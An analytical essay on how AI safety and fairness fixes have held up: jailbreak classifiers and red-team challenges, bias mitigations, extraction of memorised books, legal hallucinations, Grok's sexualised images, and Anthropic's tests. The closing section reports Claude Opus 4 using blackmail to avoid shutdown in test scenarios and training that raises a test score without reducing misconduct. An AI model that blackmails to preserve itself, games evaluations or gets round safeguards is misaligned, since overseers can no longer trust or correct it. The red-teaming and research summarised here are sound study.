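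Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

The company then built a lighter version and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. Claude's own training failed to stop 86% of them, and adding the classifiers reduced that to 4.4%. The new version refused about 0.38% more harmless requests, which was not a statistically significant difference in the sample of 5,000 conversations, and used 23.7% more computation.

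In February 2025 Anthropic put a protected model online for a week and challenged the public to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and that another's method was a borderline case. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

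When the challenge opened on 3 February, a reviewer could truthfully have said that outsiders had spent 3,000 hours testing the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. A week later, that claim would have been badly out of date, at least for the system that was online.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told entrants whether an answer was detailed enough, while someone making a real poison would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in a commercial product it could have watched for suspicious users and updated its defences.

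The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total, or roughly 11 hours each, and nearly all of them failed. That figure measures how much testing the system received, and someone who succeeds in breaking it may need only a small part of that time.

The second generation followed in January 2026. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that further testing had found the original classifiers still vulnerable to two broad types of attack. The new system screens every exchange with a low-compute check on the model's internal activity and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which reads the question and answer together.

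| | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Extra computation | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Hours of attack testing | about 3,700, in the public challenge | more than 1,700 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 1 | 0 |

The reductions in overhead and wrongful refusals are large, and the refusal figure comes from a month of real traffic. At that rate, the company with a million harmless prompts a day would block 500 of them. Lower overhead also helps safety, because a company is more likely to keep a safeguard running if it adds 1% overhead than if it adds 24%.

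The improvement in security is harder to judge. The new system has been tested for less than half as many hours as the old one was in its public challenge, so the absence of a universal jailbreak is weaker evidence than it looks in the table. *Constitutional Classifiers* set a demanding definition of a successful attack, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on the new system, uses a similar one. The new paper, written entirely by Anthropic employees, found that no attack got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. An attack that answered five of the eight wouldn't count, although it might be enough for someone with only one question.

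The testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, which Anthropic reports as 0.005 per thousand queries. That rate shouldn't be used in a residual risk calculation as an attacker's chance of success, because it counts every attempt equally, including the clumsy ones. Another 198,000 hopeless attempts would have halved the rate without any change in the defence.

Some jailbreaks also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude's score fell from 74% to as low as 32% under certain jailbreaks. An attacker who uses one of these may get bad advice, so the share of attacks that succeed can overstate the harm. But the drop varied considerably between jailbreaks, and Anthropic expected attackers to find methods that weaken the model less.

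Claims to have broken a safeguard need checking as well. In June 2026 a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model. According to SecurityWeek, the company replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public. It added that its most important safeguards are separate from the model, so getting the model to stop refusing doesn't switch them off. This is the company's own account, but risk papers should still distinguish between getting a model to say something forbidden and the harder task of getting dangerous help that a search engine wouldn't provide.

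### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures more directly how much effort an attack takes. With the companies' cooperation, its staff try to break AI systems' defences and record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the staff had found one in every system they had tested.

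AISI's report compares how long it took to jailbreak two leading models released six months apart. On requests for help with biological weapons and similar misuse, an expert broke the earlier model in ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The later one took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expected that a novice would take far longer. It also cautioned that its test measured whether the model complied, and that a compliant answer may be wrong or too technical for a novice to use.

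The protection seven hours provides depends on who is attacking. Suppose 100 people want a chatbot's help making a poison, and 90 would give up within an hour, nine within a day, and one never. If all were as skilled as the institute's experts, a safeguard that took ten minutes to break would stop nobody, and one that took seven hours would stop the 90. A risk paper about impulsive users could fairly treat the second safeguard as a large reduction in risk, while a paper about a patient terrorist group could treat it as only a small one.

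The calculation changes if one of the successful attackers posts the jailbreak online. The 90 who had given up could then copy it in minutes, and the seven hours would have delayed them by only a day. Patching individual jailbreaks is most useful in this situation, because a company that quickly finds and blocks a shared jailbreak forces the next attacker to do all the work again.

Later results are less reassuring. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against what it called the "best defended systems". In the middle of the year, its staff tested GPT-5.6's safeguards over several rounds, and OpenAI improved them after each round. OpenAI reported that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks, such as finding security flaws and developing ways to exploit them, and seemed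 to leave the model's abilities intact.

Unlike a criminal, the institute could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the reasoning of the program that monitors conversations, and it could see at once which of its messages the system had flagged. An outsider would probably need longer. Even so, OpenAI had already used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, and a few people with inside access still found others in about an afternoon.

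The seven-hour figure was for biology and the "hours" figure was for cyberattacks, and the testers' access may have differed, so the two figures don't show a downward trend.

### Some topics are better protected than others

The strength of safeguards can vary more between topics than between models. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI said that his team needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards on biological misuse and about ten minutes to break its safeguards on other harms. He attributed the gap to companies investing in defences against a small set of dangerous requests. A model can therefore look very secure in its developer's report while users get it to write abuse on the day it is released. AISI also found that in some cases a model answered malicious requests without a jailbreak.

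Biology is easier to defend than computer security, partly because few ordinary users need the forbidden information. Security professionals do many of the same things as criminals, such as breaking into networks, but with the owner's permission. A classifier that sees only the conversation may be unable to distinguish the two. For Fable 5, Anthropic expected to block even activities like penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to attack its own systems, until it had better ways to limit access to known good users. Blocking these activities also hinders people who are trying to make systems safer.

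The monitors on GPT-5.6 show the same gap between topics. When OpenAI tested them on deliberately difficult conversations, the monitors caught 94.8% of high-risk cases in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, so they missed almost four times as large a share in cybersecurity.

Open models are the hardest to protect, because users can strip out the safeguards and the maker can't patch copies people have already downloaded. More capable models aren't necessarily better protected. When AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks, the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance.

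OpenAI reported its largest gains in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares its new model with GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. The figures are the share of attacks that each model refused:

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
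| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because programs had generated these prompts to beat earlier models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was bound to do badly on them. The test was also static and left out the monitors that protect the model in use. But half of the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI hadn't used in training Astra, so Astra had learned more than how to recognise one attacker's style. OpenAI also reported an improvement against attackers that adjust their approach over several messages.

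Resistance to prompt injection improved as well. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, used 1,810 attacks from its public competitions to estimate that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra, down from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. A success rate of about one scenario in 12 would still be worth reporting in a paper about assistants that read strangers' emails all day.

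Astra's better protection in biology came with more wrongful refusals. In OpenAI's test, the share of harmless biology requests refused rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. SecureBio, an outside organisation, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2%, but also blocked 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%.

### What a patch tells a reviewer

Risk papers on jailbreaks often demonstrate the danger with a particular attack, and the most common reply is that the company has patched it. How much the patch affects the paper's argument depends on whether the paper is about that attack, similar attacks, or future models.

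A patch can be very good evidence about the attack it is meant to stop, provided that the company has rerun the attack. OpenAI reran the best universal jailbreak that its own searches had found for GPT-5.6. With all blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks, almost exactly as many as it solved without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it solved 10.0%, and after further work on the safeguards it solved none. A paper that said this jailbreak still worked would be wrong, and its authors ought to correct it. They could still publish the original result with the date and model version, as a record of what had been possible.

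Patching specific attacks gives much less assurance about similar ones. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find others like them. It had found new ones after each earlier round of fixes. In the 2025 retest, RPO, which its designers had optimised against known attacks, likewise failed almost every time against new ones.

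A paper might claim that people can get serious hacking help from a chatbot, and demonstrate this with one jailbreak. Patching that jailbreak removes the demonstration but leaves most of the reasons for believing the claim. The patch is at most what Pollock called a diminisher, which weakens the case for a claim without defeating it. To answer the general claim, a reviewer would need evidence about the whole class of attacks, such as a finding that experts who used to break the safeguard in ten minutes now need seven hours. The authors would then have good reason to lower their estimate, but they would have to check that the seven-hour figure applied to hacking and not just to biology.

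OpenAI has to test whether a fix carries over to each new model. It ran old jailbreaks against Astra and found no material loss of protection. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on them no longer produced working attacks on its benchmark. Four private firms looked for new jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious break and found none. But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks, and the company added mitigations in response.

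GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper models that OpenAI released later that month, refused 85.8% and 73.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, compared with 97.3% for Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, refusing 5.8% of those prompts compared with 11.5%, although that may partly reflect which of the two models the attacking programs were developed against.

A reviewer who says that a jailbreak no longer works should therefore name the model and safeguards it was last tested on. If the paper is about GPT-6 Luna, a good result for Astra doesn't show that the jailbreak has stopped working on Luna, even though the same company released both models in the same month.

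## How fixes for bias have held up

Bias does harm in ordinary use, so a fix for it, unlike a defence against jailbreaks, doesn't have to withstand someone trying to beat it. This might help the fix last longer, but bias is harder to measure, because a single rejected job application seldom reveals it. Researchers have to choose something they can count, such as how often a model picks applicants with certain names, and a fix can lower that count while leaving much of the bias in place.

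### Word embeddings

This happened with word embeddings, an older way of representing each word as a list of numbers, called a vector. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that simple arithmetic on these vectors revealed stereotypes. Embeddings trained on Google News articles completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

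Bolukbasi's team subtracted the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" to get a direction, and defined a word's gender bias as how far the word lies along it. Their fix moved words like "nurse" to zero on that direction, but left alone words like "mother" that are about gender by definition. In 2018 Jieyu Zhao and colleagues trained new embeddings that concentrated most of the gender information in a single number, which users could drop. Both teams reported much less bias, and their embeddings still did well on standard tests of word similarity.

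Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested both claims in *Lipstick on a Pig*. (Goldberg later criticized *Stochastic Parrots* as one-sided.) They took the 1,000 words with the strongest bias before treatment, half leaning male and half female, and had a program sort their treated vectors into two groups without gender labels. With Bolukbasi's vectors, the groups matched the words' original leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before treatment. With Zhao's, they matched 85.6% of the time, compared with 100% for embeddings trained the ordinary way.

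The two researchers also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and had it predict the leanings of 4,000 others. It was right 88.9% of the time on Bolukbasi's vectors, down from 98.3% before the fix, and 96.5% of the time on Zhao's, down from 98.7%. Guessing would be right half the time. By this test, Bolukbasi's method removed about a fifth of the classifier's advantage over guessing, and Zhao's removed less than a twentieth.

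To see how this can happen, suppose each word has only two numbers, one for its position on the he–she direction and one that reflects which other words it occurs with.

| Word | Before treatment | After treatment |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.6, −0.5 | 0, −0.5 |
| receptionist | −0.5, −0.6 | 0, −0.6 |
| captain | 0.5, 0.6 | 0, 0.6 |
| engineer | 0.6, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |

After treatment, all four words score zero for bias. But "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain", so a program trained on past decisions to rank captains above receptionists will probably also rank engineers above nurses. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers per word, so the same information can remain in many more places.

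Gonen and Goldberg accepted that Bolukbasi's method completely removed the gender direction, so it did remove bias as Bolukbasi's paper defined it. They showed that information about gender remained and warned that software for screening job applications could pick it up, but they didn't build such software to measure how many women it would turn down.

### Dialect

Developers of large language models use a different fix. They have people rate a model's answers, then train the model to produce highly rated ones, which discourages openly racist answers. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) asked whether this training also affects covert prejudice.

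Researchers gave language models tweets in African American English and in standard American English, and asked what the writers were like. The tweets included 2,019 pairs with the same meaning. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up", and its counterpart began "I am so happy". The prompts never mentioned race. When the researchers asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, its top adjectives included "passionate" and "intelligent". Its top adjectives for people who wrote in African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

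Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no training on human ratings, with GPT-3.5, which did, to isolate the effect of that training. They scored the models' adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The score for adjectives the models openly applied to African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05, while the score for adjectives they applied to writers of African American English went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be due to chance. The comparison used few measurements, so it could have missed a modest improvement in the second score, but hardly one as large as the improvement in the first.

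The researchers also set up hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had written. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. This shows that dialect can change the models' decisions as well as the adjectives they choose. The figures don't estimate how many real defendants would be harmed, because no court works like this.

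In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues repeated the dialect tests on three newer models, all from 2024, and found bias in them too. The models rated the paired tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. When the models were given one tweet at a time, most of the gaps between dialects were small to moderate. When they were given both versions together, the gaps generally widened, by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. An employer who uses a model to rank applicants is also asking it to compare them.

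Kondapally and colleagues also tried a fix, training a small Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard one. The gap shrank for half of the 12 traits when the model rated tweets one at a time. When the model compared tweets, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight, although most of these changes were smaller. A developer who tested the model only on single tweets could have reported partial success, even though an employer who used it to rank applicants might have seen no benefit.

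In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) ran a small test of a more recent commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They asked it to choose between software engineer and janitor as the job of each of 15 writers. It chose janitor for eight of them when they wrote in standard English and for 14 when they wrote in African American English. Instructing Claude to check its reasoning for dialect bias reduced the gap. Having one model criticise a draft answer and another revise it also reduced the gap, and this worked on all three models in the study. The team called its results exploratory and used another language model to score the bias.

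The largest retest also gives the most reason for caution about the size of the effect. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, had ten open models judge people as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. On average, negative words were about 17% more probable after a sentence in African American English than after the same sentence in standard English. But trivial changes, such as whether a person liked red or blue, moved the probabilities almost as much. The better evidence is that all ten models leaned against speakers of African American English as roommates, and nine did as neighbours, which random variation would be unlikely to produce. Abdullah and Orji measured the probabilities of words, so their results don't show how many people would lose a flat.

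None of these retests included the leading models of late 2026. The retests show that dialect bias persisted through several years of training against prejudice, at least in small and older models, many of which people still use.

### Word associations

Psychologists have long distinguished between the prejudices people admit to and the associations they make without thinking. Bai, Wang and colleagues applied this distinction to language models in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024, published in *PNAS* in 2025). They first confirmed that GPT-4 did well on existing bias tests. In one test, the questions didn't contain enough information to decide between two people, and GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time.

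Bai and colleagues then asked eight models to write one of two names or labels beside each word in a list. On average, the models followed 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested. In one case, GPT-4 put "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones. One could object that "black" and "white" have meanings unrelated to race, and that a model forced to choose will fall back on common associations. Bai and colleagues partly agreed. They thought a model with no such associations might be unable to recognise a stereotype, and they treated the test as a sign of where to look for discrimination.

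Researchers tested for bias by having the models make decisions about pairs of people. GPT-4 tended to suggest the white candidate for an executive job and the Black candidate for a secretarial one. The bias was much weaker when GPT-4 considered people one at a time. For example, it recommended science to female students almost as readily as the humanities. Comparing people also brought out more bias in the dialect tests.

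Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on newer models, with and without reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They used 15 of the stereotypes. To score the one about gender and careers, for instance, they added the share of career words that the model gave to a man's name to the share of family words that it gave to a woman's, and subtracted one. A model that gave Ben six of seven career words and Julia five of seven family words would score

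6/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.57

A score of one means that every word followed the stereotype, and zero means that the model had no leaning either way.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Meta's Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The associations clearly persisted in all four companies' models when the models answered without reasoning. Reasoning cut the score by more than two thirds for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models but hardly changed it for Google's and Meta's. The OpenAI comparison used two different models, so something besides reasoning may explain part of the drop. For Anthropic's Claude, the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model.

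This is good evidence that a mitigation can work, and many products now reason by default. But the same mitigation worked on one company's model and failed on another's, so a claim about "language models" in general would tell a reader little. Apsel and Jones warned that models with better scores might still treat people unequally in ways this test doesn't detect.

### Hiring

Hiring experiments come closer to measuring the actual harm. Researchers give a model job applications that are identical except for the name and record which applicants it would interview. Early studies found that a developer or employer could remove nearly all the bias just by telling the model not to discriminate.

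Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, got the same result with the same simple tests. They then kept the instructions not to discriminate but added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap between Black and white applicants' interview rates grew from two percentage points to 11 for one open model, Mistral Small, and was between six and nine points for leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

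These gaps favoured Black applicants over white ones, and similar but usually smaller gaps favoured women. The researchers suspected that the models were responding to phrases about diversity in the company descriptions, but removing those phrases made little difference. Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning first removed the racial gap, but it returned when the researchers added that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview. Karvonen and Marks also checked 63 applications on which Claude had changed its decision when only the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or sex.

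They had more success with a change inside the model. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, much like word embeddings. The researchers found the direction in these numbers that best separated Black from white applicants, and another that separated men from women. They then moved every application to the midpoint between the two groups' averages on each direction. For example, if men averaged 3 on the gender direction and women averaged 1, every application would get a 2.

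This is close to what Bolukbasi's team had done to word embeddings, but Karvonen and Marks judged the result by the model's hiring decisions rather than by the direction they had removed. The remaining gaps were typically under one percentage point and always under 2.5. The researchers had found the directions using invented examples that stated or hinted at a person's race and sex, but the fix also worked on real résumés without names, where the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college. Two of the four models lost less than half a point on a test of general knowledge, and the worst affected lost 3.7 points.

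An employer who rents a model over the internet usually can't edit its internals, so only the developer could apply this fix to most commercial products. The results also come from the people who designed the method, as do the good results for jailbreak detectors.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) provides the best evidence that bias has fallen across the industry. It compares 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. Each model decided whether to call back the applicants in 24,024 pairs, where the two applicants differed only in having a typically Black or typically white name. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, called back white applicants 2.12 percentage points more often. An experiment had found a somewhat smaller gap, 1.6 points, among large American employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white applicants. Four had no clear preference, and nine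 favoured Black applicants by up to three points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, was close to neutral on both race and sex.

The results from eight companies make it unlikely that the old preference for white names disappeared by accident. But with only one model from 2023, it is unclear how typical that preference was. Gao and colleagues did not tell the models to avoid discrimination, so the change probably came from how companies trained them. However, Gao and colleagues asked for a one-word answer about a short profile, and the earlier experiment on realistic detail suggests that a model can be neutral in such a test but biased in use.

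An average gap can also be small because opposite differences cancel out. For one small Llama model, changing the name changed the decision in 3,643 pairs (15%), although the overall gap was only three points. Even among the models with no clear preference, at least 547 pairs got different decisions. Some of these differences may be reactions to particular names rather than to race, but an applicant could still miss an interview because of their name.

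The results are less encouraging when models are asked about pay instead of interviews. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, most of them several years old, on male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Every model estimated salaries 1% to 2.8% higher for the men. Part of the gap came from wording, because the researchers had described the men with words like "decisive" and the women with words like "empathetic". When the wording was the same for both, three of the four models tested still gave higher estimates for men, at least when acting as an ordinary recruiter.

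One of the five was a DeepSeek model. Gao and colleagues had found that DeepSeek-V3.1 called women back about two percentage points more often than men. The two teams may have used different versions, but a model could easily favor women for interviews and still predict lower pay for them. A risk paper warning now that language models favor white men for interviews would need to address the newer evidence, while a paper about pay would have much less to correct.

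### Google Photos

In 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software engineer, reported that Google's Photos app had labelled pictures of him and a friend as "gorillas". Google apologised and then, according to Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS*, blocked the words "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" instead of retraining the system.

PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) reported that the app still couldn't find pictures of gorillas eight years after the incident. An undated Museum of Failure account, written nearly a decade after the incident, describes the block as still in place.

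Removing the word "gorilla" from a photo app's labels is one of the most durable fixes for bias on record. The app can't apply that label to a person, whichever model it uses. Users lost very little, since few of them have many photos of gorillas. Customers of a system that screens job applicants would lose much more from the same approach, because the function that causes the harm is the one they are paying for.

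The block also leaves the inherent risk unknown. Google may have improved its image recognition enough that the mistake would no longer happen, but outsiders can't tell by using the app. A reviewer could rightly correct a paper about Google Photos by pointing out that the app no longer gives people this label, but that fact is no evidence about another company's software or about insulting labels that nobody had thought to block.

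### What Dean's objection was worth

In a December 2020 email, Jeff Dean complained that *Stochastic Parrots* hadn't taken account of recent research on how to mitigate bias. A fair summary of that research would have included both the methods for reducing bias in word embeddings and Gonen and Goldberg's retest of them. In the retest, which was more than a year old by then, they concluded that such methods "should not be trusted for providing gender-neutral modeling".

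Dean was therefore right that a survey of the subject should have said more about mitigation, and it was reasonable to ask for another paragraph. But his objection was a poor reason to think the harm was under control, because some of the best-known research supported the authors' pessimism. He may have had better studies in mind, including some on language models rather than embeddings, but he named none.

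Later research supports him in one respect. Companies greatly reduced the openly prejudiced text their models produce, and models no longer favor white applicants in simple hiring tests. Anyone who expected in 2020 that engineers would make progress on bias was right. But much of this progress came from training general-purpose chatbots on human ratings, which companies did only after the paper came out, so the paper can't be faulted for omitting it.

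Research on less obvious bias supports the authors' point that auditors need to know beforehand which groups to check. According to Hofmann and colleagues, developers commonly tested for overt racism but not covert racism, so dialect prejudice could go unnoticed in models that seemed to be improving. As late as 2025, *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, by Lin and Li, described research on mitigating implicit bias as still limited.

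Bender and her colleagues could have answered Dean's point about embeddings without changing their conclusion. They could have added two sentences, one saying that researchers had developed ways to remove gender bias from word embeddings and another saying that a retest had found most of the bias still there.

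## How fixes for other failures have held up

Most jailbreak defences and debiasing methods come from research papers, which describe a method and report a test. Companies announce many other fixes in advertisements, posts and press statements, which give readers little beyond a conclusion. The handful of cases here show several ways a claim can be partly true and still mislead. They were chosen for variety, so they can't show how often such claims mislead.

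### Books inside the model

The memorisation paper that Google's reviewers softened in 2020 included an example of a language model reproducing a page of a Harry Potter novel. *Extracting books from production language models* (January 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model, reproduced the entire first Harry Potter novel and George Orwell's *1984* almost word for word.

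Developers had trained their chatbots not to recite long passages, but this training doesn't delete the text, so a model that refuses to recite a chapter may still be able to produce it. In late 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to produce more than 10,000 passages of its training data for about $200 in fees, although it seldom recited anything in normal use.

In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) used Meta's Llama 3 models to reconstruct nearly all of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from only its first 500 tokens (words and word fragments), or about a page. They also recovered large parts of several other books, with more success for popular ones, which probably occur many times in the training data. They then confirmed that the safeguards in the chat version of Llama 3.1 could be undone by changing only a tiny fraction of the model's weights, so the safeguards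 had evidently suppressed the books' text without removing it from the model.

How much a model memorises depends heavily on the book. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) compared 14 models on 200 books by measuring how likely each model was to continue a passage exactly for 50 tokens. Most models had memorised little of some books, but the two largest Llama models seemed to have memorised most of several others, and a few in full. A risk paper would therefore be wrong about many books if it said that language models contain the books they were trained on. A company's claim that its model doesn't store them would also be wrong for some of the most valuable ones.

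In the 2026 study, researchers tested four commercial models on 14 books, usually once per book, and most runs reproduced part of the first chapter before diverging from it. They declined to rank the models. Nobody is likely to receive a whole novel by accident, so the safeguards may work well enough for a paper about ordinary readers. But they have failed against people who set out to get the text. They also have no bearing on whether a model's weights amount to an unauthorised copy, because a refusal does not change the weights.

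### Legal research without invented cases

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently, which researchers call hallucination. The best-known danger for lawyers is an invented court case, since a judge may punish anyone who cites one. In 2023 several companies told lawyers that they had dealt with this by using retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a database of real documents and the model answers from what it found. Casetext advertised the method as "eliminating" hallucinations, Thomson Reuters wrote of avoiding them, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations.

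Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested these promises in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They registered their plan in advance, so they couldn't choose the questions or the scoring after seeing the answers. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. If the best tool hallucinated as often on a lawyer's ordinary questions, ten questions would have an 84% chance of producing at least one hallucination (1 − 0.83¹⁰).

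Yet the tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, the general-purpose model the researchers used for comparison. Retrieval did reduce the problem, and a paper on AI in law that ignored it would have exaggerated the danger. The test would have supported the vendors if they had claimed only that their tools made fewer errors than an ordinary chatbot.

LexisNexis also had a narrower defence, because it had promised only that its citations would be sound, not its answers. But a program can link every sentence to a real case and still misstate what the court decided. Magesh and Surani counted an answer as a hallucination if the cited source didn't support it, which seems the right standard for anyone who has to rely on the answer. A lawyer can catch an invented case by looking it up, but she has to do the reading she bought the tool to avoid if she wants to catch a false description of a real one.

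The researchers noted that the claims were hard to assess because the products were closed. Customers therefore saw the advertisements months before they saw the error rates. Those rates are for the 2024 tools and may be too high for current versions, but an author would need a newer test to claim that a current version does better.

### Grok's pictures of real people

In late December 2025, Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, was altering photographs at users' request to show people in revealing clothes. According to an analysis cited in *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Grok's image generator produced up to 6,700 sexualised images an hour during one day. After several governments threatened to suspend the service, X first limited image editing to paying users and then, in January 2026, announced a worldwide block on altered images of "real people in revealing clothing".

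The earliest outside check gave weak evidence at best that Grok's block on pictures of real people had failed. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reported a think tank's finding that an overwhelming majority of the content users made with Grok in mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity. But nudity alone doesn't show that the block failed, since users can also ask for pictures of people who don't exist.

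Nine reporters then tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), giving it photographs along with requests that described abuse. According to a summary of the results by the security company Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of the first 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told it that the subject was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Five days later, it produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts, some of which stated that the person hadn't consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* reports that Grok edited photos even after being told that they showed victims of abuse.

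The rate fell from 82% to 67% between the two rounds. With so few prompts, a drop that large could easily be chance, so it is poor evidence that X was steadily fixing the problem.

One part of the fix did work. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing such images in the same volume. X's new curbs were on Grok's public output, and reporters were still getting images from the chatbot itself. In the terms of the residual risk formula, the effect may have been large but the coverage was not. A paper about public harassment on X in February 2026 should have given the block considerable credit, while a paper about people making such images in private, to blackmail or torment someone they know, should have given it very little.

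Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts, so a reviewer could correctly have said that the industry knew how to prevent this harm. This is a strong argument that X could have done better, but it would not have helped a woman whose photograph somebody had uploaded to Grok.

### Blackmail and the perfect score

Developers increasingly let models act as agents that send emails and run programs without a person approving every step. In 2025 Anthropic placed such agents in invented dilemmas. In one, the model could avoid being shut down by threatening to reveal an affair. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's May 2026 post *Teaching Claude why*. The same post reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a "perfect score" on the test. The Next Web reported this as Anthropic saying it had eliminated the behaviour from its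 production models, which is a broader claim than a perfect score on one set of scenarios.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account from the company, gives good reasons for caution about the score. The researchers first tried the obvious remedy. They generated thousands of dilemmas resembling those in the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an assistant behaving well in them. They then tried examples in which the assistant also explained its values, and finally examples in which a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

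| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Good behaviour in dilemmas like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows have the same score, but the advice examples are better evidence of a fix. They are not much like the test, so the good behaviour of a model trained on them must have carried over from one setting to another. That model also did best overall on a separate automated audit for misconduct in many other situations. Training on dilemmas like the test improved the test score but did not reduce misconduct on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer.

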